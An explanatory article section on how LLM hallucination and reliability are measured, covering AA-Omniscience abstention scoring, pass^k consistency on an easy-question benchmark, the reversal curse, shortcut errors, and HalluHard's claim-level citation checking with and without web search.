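Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found them almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This suggests models haven't gained much from seeing the public questions in training.

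In late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed these leaders on each measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (second-highest effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

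These figures let us estimate roughly how two of the models answered. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or only partly answered. Artificial Analysis' formula would put its hallucination rate at around 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. When it committed to an answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1.

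Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious. Its hallucination rate was 4% and its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. The most knowledgeable model is therefore not the one with the lowest hallucination rate, and the two would suit different users.

News reports have often blurred these distinctions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives that rate "on factual questions", which sounds like four false answers per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis' page lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, and neither is a share of all questions. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the top score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. But Carbon lost most of its missing points on questions it didn't fully answer, not through false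 answers.

The rankings also change quickly. The PYMNTS article *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, has overtaken Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index.

That index now rewards abstention somewhat. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy 10% of the total score and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. The abstainer from the earlier example, with 60 correct answers and no errors, would earn 6 + 5 = 11 of these 15 points. The guesser, with 64 correct answers and 36 errors, would earn 6.4 + 0 = 6.4. At least one prominent leaderboard has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommended, although its other eight tests carry 85% of the weight.

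### What developers report in system cards

Developers also publish factuality results in the system cards for new models, usually on tests they choose themselves. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's score on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, as 70.2% correct. On 100Q-Hard, another set of difficult questions, the model got 60.1% of all the questions right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The card also reports 70.8% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but on an older, easier version of that test, so the score doesn't mean that Mythos Preview knows more than Fable 5.1.

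OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 describes a test that uses prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access to check the replies. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of the reasoning version's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is much higher because one response can contain many claims. Neither figure can be compared with a SimpleQA error rate, because SimpleQA was designed to be hard and ordinary conversations include far more easy questions.

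Results on private tests are hard to interpret. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reduced factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% of responses on internal benchmarks. Without knowing what share of questions the model declined, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from better knowledge and how much from abstaining. Similarly, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, including the internal hallucination benchmark.

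## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of hard questions about facts that a model may never have learned. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 prompts that need almost no specialised knowledge. One shows several coffee mugs, and the model must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the benchmark is meant to measure whether models can solve such tasks, and slight variations of them, every time.

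*Humanity's First Exam*, a DeepMind technical report (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 136 families of four prompts. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each model answered every prompt six times, without a system prompt, web search or code.

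OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best. It answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but only 92.4% on the main score, which requires 16 correct answers in a family, four for each variant. On the main score, Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, got 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%. The technical report gives the top five models' average as 85.8%. Press coverage mostly agrees, although *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) gives 85.6%.

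### How DeepMind chose the questions

The researchers chose which skills to test by looking at popular social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They then wrote new seed questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be easy to explain and easy for an ordinary person to solve, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

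The exam is therefore much harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, as TruthfulQA was for GPT-3. The effect is probably smaller for Astra, because the five models the researchers tested in May and June 2026 were older.

This selection may also affect the ranking. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than for GPT. DeepMind is also testing its own company's models against rivals, and it keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, which stops other developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from inspecting them. Still, Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no Google model came first.

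The questions are a little harder for people than the name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. The exam shows that the best models make mistakes on simple questions, but not that people make fewer.

Humanity's First Exam is also largely a test of vision. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image, and mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. The text questions include only 12 prompts on general arithmetic and 8 on cause and effect. The overall score is therefore weaker evidence of faulty deduction than it might seem.

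### At least one right, or all of them

Benchmarks often report pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right on a single attempt. With k attempts, pass@k is the chance that at least one is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being right, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, but pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k matters more for a task that nobody checks.

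With n answers to a prompt, of which c are right, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. There are 15 ways to pick four answers out of six. If one of the six is wrong, five of those 15 picks avoid it, so pass^4 is 1/3. With two wrong answers it falls to 1/15, and with three or more it is zero. DeepMind appears to have estimated the main score, family pass^4, in this way, because 92.4% of 136 families is 125.7, which is not a whole number.

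The more lenient score, family pass@4, apparently requires only one right answer per family. The top five models all scored 100% on it. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1.

A wide gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 can come from erratic answers, from a missing ability, or from both. Humanity's First Exam presents it as the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. But a model that always solved three variants and never solved the fourth would score 100% on family pass@4 and zero on family pass^4, even though it is consistent on every prompt and just can't do one of them.

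### Why the attempts are not independent

It is tempting to work backwards from Astra's 92.4% to its accuracy on a single attempt. If all 16 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that accuracy would be

0.924^(1/16) ≈ 0.995.

So Astra would be wrong about once in 200 attempts, but its measured accuracy was 97.8%, or about one error in 45. If each of 16 independent attempts had a 97.8% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 70% of the time, far below 92.4%.

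The two figures conflict because Astra's errors cluster. About 72 of its 3,264 answers (544 × 6) were wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, around 56 of the 136 families would have contained at least one. But under the usual estimate, a family with any error loses at least two-thirds of its credit. Astra lost the equivalent of about 10.3 families, so its errors must have come from roughly 10 to 15 families, with an average of five to seven wrong answers out of 24 in each.

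This total is about what we would expect if one variant failed on nearly every attempt and the other three succeeded, although errors spread across the variants could produce the same total. It also means that asking Astra the same question again would often produce another wrong answer, as happened with many of the high-confidence errors that Huang and colleagues resampled.

A model with a high pass^k answers most questions correctly on all k attempts, but its remaining errors can be harder to notice. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always gets the same 90 questions out of 100 right and gives the same wrong answers to the other ten. Both have 90% accuracy, but the second has a pass^4 of 90%, compared with 66% for the first. A user who repeats a question to the second model will never see a wrong answer change.

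Clustering also matters for longer tasks. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because errors compound. At 97%, it would fail just over half of 23-step tasks if errors were independent and each one ruined the task. In practice, a model might complete hundreds of steps of a kind it always gets right, but fail every task that contains a step it can't do.

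### Letters hidden inside tokens

Some simple errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, begin with how text enters the model. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, "DEEPSEEK" becomes the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. A person can count the Ds by looking at each letter, but the model receives only a number for each token, and that number doesn't show which letters the token contains. To count them, the model must have learned the token's spelling from its training text.

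Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. It answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, but the right answer is 1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word first and then counted correctly. Spelling helps because each letter usually becomes its own token, so the model can count them one at a time.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A likely explanation is that a model can split a word into letters by writing more text, but writing more text doesn't give it a better view of an image. If the values that represent the neon sign don't clearly record the colour of a letter, further reasoning starts from the same poor information.

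### Random choices

A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the right answer to a simple question has a probability of 98%, the chatbot will give a different answer about once in 50 attempts, even with the same question and model.

A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. The model divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If the right token scores 3 points higher than the only alternative, its probability is 95% at a temperature of 1 and 99.8% at 0.5. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. This makes correct answers more consistent, but if a wrong token scores highest, the model will pick it almost every time.

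Random choices can do more damage in a chain of reasoning, because each token becomes part of the text that the model continues. After a wrong intermediate result, the most probable continuation may build on it. But a model can also go back and correct the mistake, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make errors more likely.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how much models depend on the exact form of a question. For their benchmark, *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates whose names and numbers they could change. A model that had learned the method should do equally well on every version, but models' scores varied between versions and usually fell when the numbers changed. Part of the fall may have come from new numbers that made the arithmetic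 harder.

Adding an irrelevant detail had the larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In school problems, a number that follows "but" usually belongs in the calculation, so a model that has learned this pattern may use the five.

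Such additions lowered the accuracy of the worst-affected model, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, by about 65 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, fell by about 17 points. These results are old by the standards of the field, and they don't show that current models would fail the question about Oliver's kiwis.

Humanity's First Exam is more recent, and its variants also change the details of a question while keeping the logic. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of these prompts correctly on a single attempt. Most of the remaining errors were visual, so changing the wording of a short text question now seems to cause the best models relatively little trouble. Weaker models do much worse, as the score of 18.6% shows.

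### Facts that work in one direction

A model can also fail to draw a simple inference from something it has learned. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as a sentence naming the director of a film that doesn't exist. The models could give the description when prompted with the name, but when prompted with the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

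The study found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

The next-word loss explains why a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after "Tom Cruise's mother is", but it doesn't train the model to produce "Tom Cruise" after her name. People write about Cruise far more often than about his mother, so most texts train the model only to get from his name to hers.

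This is a failure of recall more than of logic, because models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt. A current reasoning model may also be able to work around the failure by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, but only if the list includes Cruise. For an obscure person, it may have no plausible list to work through.

### When a familiar association overrides the question

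A model may have all the information it needs and still answer wrongly out of habit. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because in most texts 50 metres is a distance people walk, but the user needs to bring the car.

Hu and colleagues describe this as a competition between two paths. The model picks out a cue in the prompt, which they call a key, then retrieves a task that goes with the key, and answers accordingly. In the car-wash question, the distance leads to ordinary travel advice, while the words "car wash" lead to a check on whether the plan would work. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is a weighted sum over all such paths:

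P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t),

where k is the key and t the task.

Under their theorem, when a shortcut path competes with the correct one, the odds of the shortcut answer over the correct answer are roughly the ratio of how common the two paths were in pretraining, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly each leads to its answer. If the shortcut was nine times as common and both paths lead equally strongly to their answers, the model will answer wrongly about 90% of the time.

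The theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two paths, so the model ignores the evidence that should decide the question. This is a strong assumption. If the evidence instead favoured the correct path by 20 to 1, the odds would become 20 to 9 in favour of the correct answer, a probability of about 69%. Hu and colleagues accept that their assumption fails when the model has often seen the two cues together in training and has learned which one matters. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a shortcut outweighs the correct path, but doesn't predict how often it will.

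Humanity's First Exam gives two new tests to GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with web search and other tools turned off. The first has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question contains a short biography that broadly fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules out one of them. A simple example describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the possible answers. The word "not" rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because special relativity is so closely associated with him.

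Error rates on the version that depends most on recall ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The researchers also asked about the decisive facts separately. The model often answered these questions correctly but still chose the wrong scientist, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the errors.

This evidence comes from the models' answers, and Hu and colleagues did not observe the two paths inside the models. A correct answer to a separate question also doesn't prove that the model can recall the fact reliably. The model might have answered differently on another attempt, or when the fact appeared inside a long biography.

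The second test has 500 everyday choices like the car-wash question. Hu and colleagues took common word associations from a public dataset and had GPT write scenarios in which the tempting option breaks a practical constraint. The error rates were:

| Model family | Errors out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 36.4% |

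The questions are designed as traps, so these error rates are much higher than one would expect for ordinary advice. They show that some widely used models still get such questions wrong in 2026, and that models differ greatly in how often they do. GPT's role in writing the questions may have raised or lowered its own score.

### What RLHF can and can't change

Developers choose the tokeniser before pretraining, so RLHF can't reveal the letters that tokens hide, but it can change how the model deals with them. If the model is right more often when it spells out the word first, outcome-based reinforcement learning makes it more likely to do so. The reversal curse is harder to treat this way, because rewarding the right answer only helps if the model sometimes produces it. If a model never connects Mary Lee Pfeiffer with her son, there is no correct answer to reward.

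RLHF has a more direct effect on random errors, because preference training tends to widen the margin between the leading answer and its rivals. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and training raises the leading answer's probability from 60% to 98%:

| Leading answer | Chance of a right answer | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% → 98% | 97% → nearly 100% | 13% → 92% |
| Wrong | 40% → 2% | 87% → 8% | 3% → nearly 0% |

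The change in training makes the model far more dependable when its leading answer is right, as it is on most easy questions. When the leading answer is wrong, the model almost never gives the right answer in four attempts, though before the change it usually did so at least once.

Human feedback should help with shortcut errors for the same reason it helps with popular misconceptions. Any rater can see that walking to a car wash leaves the car at home, and the model can usually produce the correct advice. If the correction teaches the model to check whether a plan is possible, the improvement should carry over to similar questions, but the model might learn only that people drive to car washes.

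The last few errors are also hard to train away because they rarely occur. If a model gets a question right 98% of the time and the GRPO algorithm samples eight attempts, all eight will be right about 85% of the time, so the algorithm usually has no wrong attempt to learn from. Developers can focus on questions that models still fail, but they have to find them first. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions of this kind, which it wants for future versions of the exam, in a competition that runs until 15 December 2026.

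### Answers that change from day to day

DeepMind tested models without web search on questions whose answers don't change. Full Fact tested chatbots for ten weeks in conditions closer to ordinary use. Its fact-checkers assessed whether each chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when they rephrased the question. They found clear failures in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

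Rare failures like these are easy to miss. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of error each day, independently of other days, it has about an even chance of making at least one mistake in ten weeks. Someone who asks only once will almost certainly get the right answer and can't tell whether that day was an exception.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Full Fact also found that several chatbots presented one nation's rules as if they applied across the whole UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A chatbot that repeated this mistake every day could still do well on consistency.

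The causes of the changes are also harder to identify than in DeepMind's test. Between Sunday and Monday, a chatbot's developer may have updated the model, its search may have found different pages, or the correct answer may have changed. Random sampling could also produce a different answer without any of these changes. To separate these causes, a tester would need to ask the same question several times on the same day and record the pages the chatbot used.

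## HalluHard: long answers that are right in outline and wrong in detail

SimpleQA and similar tests ask for short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong as a whole. Many chatbot answers are several paragraphs long and mix true statements with false ones. Even one sentence can be partly right. For example, "The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 in the singer's former home in Kingston" has the correct city and building, but the year should be 1986. A single grade for that sentence would either ignore the correct details or miss the error.

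### Checking one claim at a time

Researchers deal with this by splitting an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements a grader can check separately, and grading each one against the evidence they find. A well-known version of this method is FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. The sentence about the museum makes three claims (the city, the building and the year) and would score two out of three.

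In 2024, Wei and colleagues automated the checking with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. A language model extracts the claims and writes five Google queries for each one, using the results of each query to write the next. It then decides whether the results support the claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE uses only the short snippets in the search results, not the full pages. It may therefore reject a true claim if the decisive evidence is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

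Precision alone favours answers with few claims. An answer consisting only of "The museum is in Kingston" would score 100%. Claim-based tests therefore usually also report recall, which measures how much of the relevant information an answer includes.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

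0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Such answers contain one error on average, and almost two-thirds contain at least one. For 90% of 20-claim answers to be entirely correct, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being true.

In practice, a claim is more likely to be unsupported when it follows another unsupported claim in the same answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and this ratio rose to 2.85 as the models got larger. The ratio would be 1 if claims were independent.

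Some of this clustering arises because models know some topics better than others. An answer about an unfamiliar topic may contain unsupported claims throughout, even if none of them causes the next. Among answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio fell but stayed above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.08 to 1.71. The ratio also rises when a model makes fewer errors after a supported claim, so a higher ratio in larger models doesn't mean they make more errors.

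Clustering of this size barely changes the share of answers that are entirely correct. If 5% of claims are still wrong overall, and the risk of an error depends only on whether the previous claim was wrong, a ratio of 1.71 raises that share from 36% to 37% for 20-claim answers. A ratio of 2.85 raises it to 39%.

### What HalluHard tests

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court can admit testimony that, the night before an alleged assault, a mechanic talked about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. One programming task is to name five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking protocol. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have 5 to 30 citations, and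 half have more than 1,000.

After each answer, a second language model generates the user's follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. A program then extracts the claims, and a third model, the judge, searches for the sources and reads relevant parts of their full text, including PDFs. It runs up to five rounds of searches per claim, stopping when it has enough evidence. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields that require citations, and checked up to five claims per answer.

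For programming, the judge instead reads the whole answer, because a function that looks invented on its own may be defined elsewhere in the answer. The answer fails if it installs or imports a nonexistent package or calls a nonexistent function. For example, an answer would fail for calling "read_jsonl" in the data library pandas, which has no such function.

These are the hallucination rates, first without and then with web search, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways:

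| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated "in about 30 percent of cases". Outside programming, that rate is a share of claims, not of answers, so the share of answers with at least one failed claim must be much higher. In a sample of ten research answers that people checked by hand, each contained about 12 claims. If 29.6% of claims fail, an answer of that length contains three or four failures on average. If the failures were independent, only about 1.5% of such answers would have none.

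These models all came out in 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Within each company's range, the more capable models generally had lower hallucination rates. Among OpenAI's models, the average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all without search and with little or no reasoning.

### A real source that doesn't support the claim

The judge checks two things about each claim. Reference grounding means the cited source exists and the citation details are correct. Content grounding means the source supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check.

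Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a claim about SimpleQA. A model, citing Wei and colleagues' 2024 paper, wrote that SimpleQA covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passes because the paper exists and is cited correctly. But SimpleQA's creators deliberately chose questions whose answers don't change over time, so the content fails. A reader would have to read the paper, rather than just confirm that it exists, to notice the mistake.

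On the research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. Most claims with a bad reference also fail on content, so these figures overlap. Subtracting reference failures from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a source correctly but misreport what it contains:

| Model, research questions | Reference fails | Reference passes, content fails | Both pass |
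|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the bad references but hardly changed the share of claims that misreport a correctly cited source, which was nearly half with and without search. This makes its answers harder to check, because about 53% of claims made with search have a problem, but a reader who only confirms that the sources exist will find one in about 6%.

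Opus 4.5 improved on both checks. Fan and colleagues think the difference between Claude and GPT may come from their sources. With search, Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, while GPT retrieved research papers more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so GPT may have found the right paper and then described it without reading it.

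Without search, models rely on what they learned in training. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names appear on many web pages, while a paper's finer points and a function's exact behaviour often appear only in the full text or documentation. This would explain why a model can remember that a paper exists and roughly what it is about but get its details wrong. It also fits the programming results, where models invented function calls more often than packages. Most models made the fewest errors in Python, the most widely used of the four languages tested. GPT-5 failed on 28.7% of Python answers and more than 60% of those in Scala and Elixir.

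### What the rates leave out

A failed claim is not necessarily false. The judge fails a reference for any wrong detail, even if the source exists. It rejected one citation of a physics article for giving the last page as 644 instead of 645, although a human checker accepted it. The judge also fails a claim's content if the source supports only part of it. One answer cited Carol Dweck's book for the view that teachers should help struggling students by asking questions instead of solving problems for them, and added sample questions for physics lessons. The judge failed the claim because the sample questions weren't in the book, though they could still be good advice.

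This partly explains why HalluHard's rates are so much higher than those of earlier tests. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate as low as about 1% on LongFact, the test that accompanied SAFE, while GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 87.3% on HalluHard's research questions. Neither rate applies to chatbot answers in general. LongFact covers subjects that are well documented on the web, while HalluHard includes obscure papers and requires a source that fully supports each claim.

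The judge also makes mistakes. For the ten research answers, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human agreed with the judge on content 86% of the time. An error of 12 to 14 points could considerably change a rate of 30%, but it can't account for a rate of 84%.

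The human check also shows how hard these errors are for raters to catch. The two postgraduate annotators needed about ten hours for ten answers because they first had to understand the cited papers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked at least four outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. At an hour per output, that would have taken more than 130,000 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work per contractor. Most of those outputs were much easier to check than a technical answer with citations. But the reward model learns from what raters notice, and raters comparing technical answers at that scale probably notice a poor outline far more often than a wrong detail.

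HalluHard can't show how much RLHF contributes to the errors, because it tested only post-trained models and had no base models for comparison.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short-answer questions to find out when models abstain. Some were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, an artwork by Abir Karmakar. In others, they used the same wording to ask about things that don't exist, for example by asking which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by "Aisha K. Belmonte". Models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but give wrong answers about real ones.

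HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, calls this a "dangerous middle zone". The training data contain enough about an obscure artwork to make a question about it seem answerable, but not enough to answer it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy fits the same description, because the model recognised his name but didn't know his papers. The invented titles may also have been easy to spot because they sound invented, so the experiment doesn't prove that models were checking their own knowledge.

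A test using only made-up names can therefore make a model look more cautious than it is. The format matters too, since models abstained much more often on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. A model asked only for an artwork's dimensions can decline the whole question, but in a long answer it would have to leave out the detail or interrupt an otherwise confident paragraph to admit that it doesn't know.

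### Errors that lead to more errors

Because a model continues from its own earlier text, one wrong detail can lead to others. If it writes that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 and then relates the opening to Marley's death in 1981, the continuation consistent with that date is "six years later", although the museum opened five years after he died.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this effect within single answers. They wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When shown these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. In these cases the models had enough knowledge to reject the claim, but they made it anyway to justify what they had already written. Both models are old, and the questions were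 chosen to provoke the effect, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

HalluHard found signs of a similar effect across turns. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Models also repeated some incorrect references from their first answers in later turns. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes.

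Their evidence for this is limited. Most of the incorrect references never reappeared, so repetition alone may explain only part of the rise. The difficulty of the later questions also seems to matter. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones because they ask for more detail. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions narrowing from building a program to fixing one function. A stronger test would give a model the same follow-up question once after its original answer and once after a corrected version.

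### More reasoning, more claims

Reasoning before an answer generally helped the GPT models on HalluHard, but it made almost no difference to DeepSeek's, whose average rate was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. More reasoning also led to longer answers with more claims and sources. Fan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions, and multiplying their rates by the number of claims gives the last column:

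| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims | Failed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 |

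For Opus 4.5, more reasoning slightly lowered the rate of failed claims but raised their number by 19%, because the model made more claims. The true increase may be larger, since the count includes at most five claims per answer. GPT-5.2 made fewer failed claims at high effort than at any other setting, so longer reasoning doesn't always raise the number.

A user deciding whether to believe one claim needs the rate column, while a lawyer who has to verify a whole document before filing it needs the column with the number of failures.

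### Does web search make such tests out of date?

Tests without search may no longer show how people use chatbots, because most leading chatbots can look things up. This concern has some force for short factual questions. With search, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, close to the highest possible score because about 3% of the questions are faulty.

HalluHard's results show that search is less effective for long answers. It halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but the resulting 30% is still high. The benefit also depended on the subject. Search roughly halved GPT-5.2's rate in programming but did not lower it in law, where it went from 33.5% to 35.6%. For Opus 4.5, search lowered the rate in law but not in programming, where it rose slightly. Both small increases could be due to chance.

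Checking every claim as thoroughly as HalluHard's judge can would also take a lot of searching, up to 60 rounds for an answer with 12 claims. A model that searches less must choose which claims to check and will tend to skip the ones it is wrongly confident about. Fan and colleagues conclude that models need better awareness of their own uncertainty and should rely on search for obscure facts. Tests without search remain useful for measuring that awareness.

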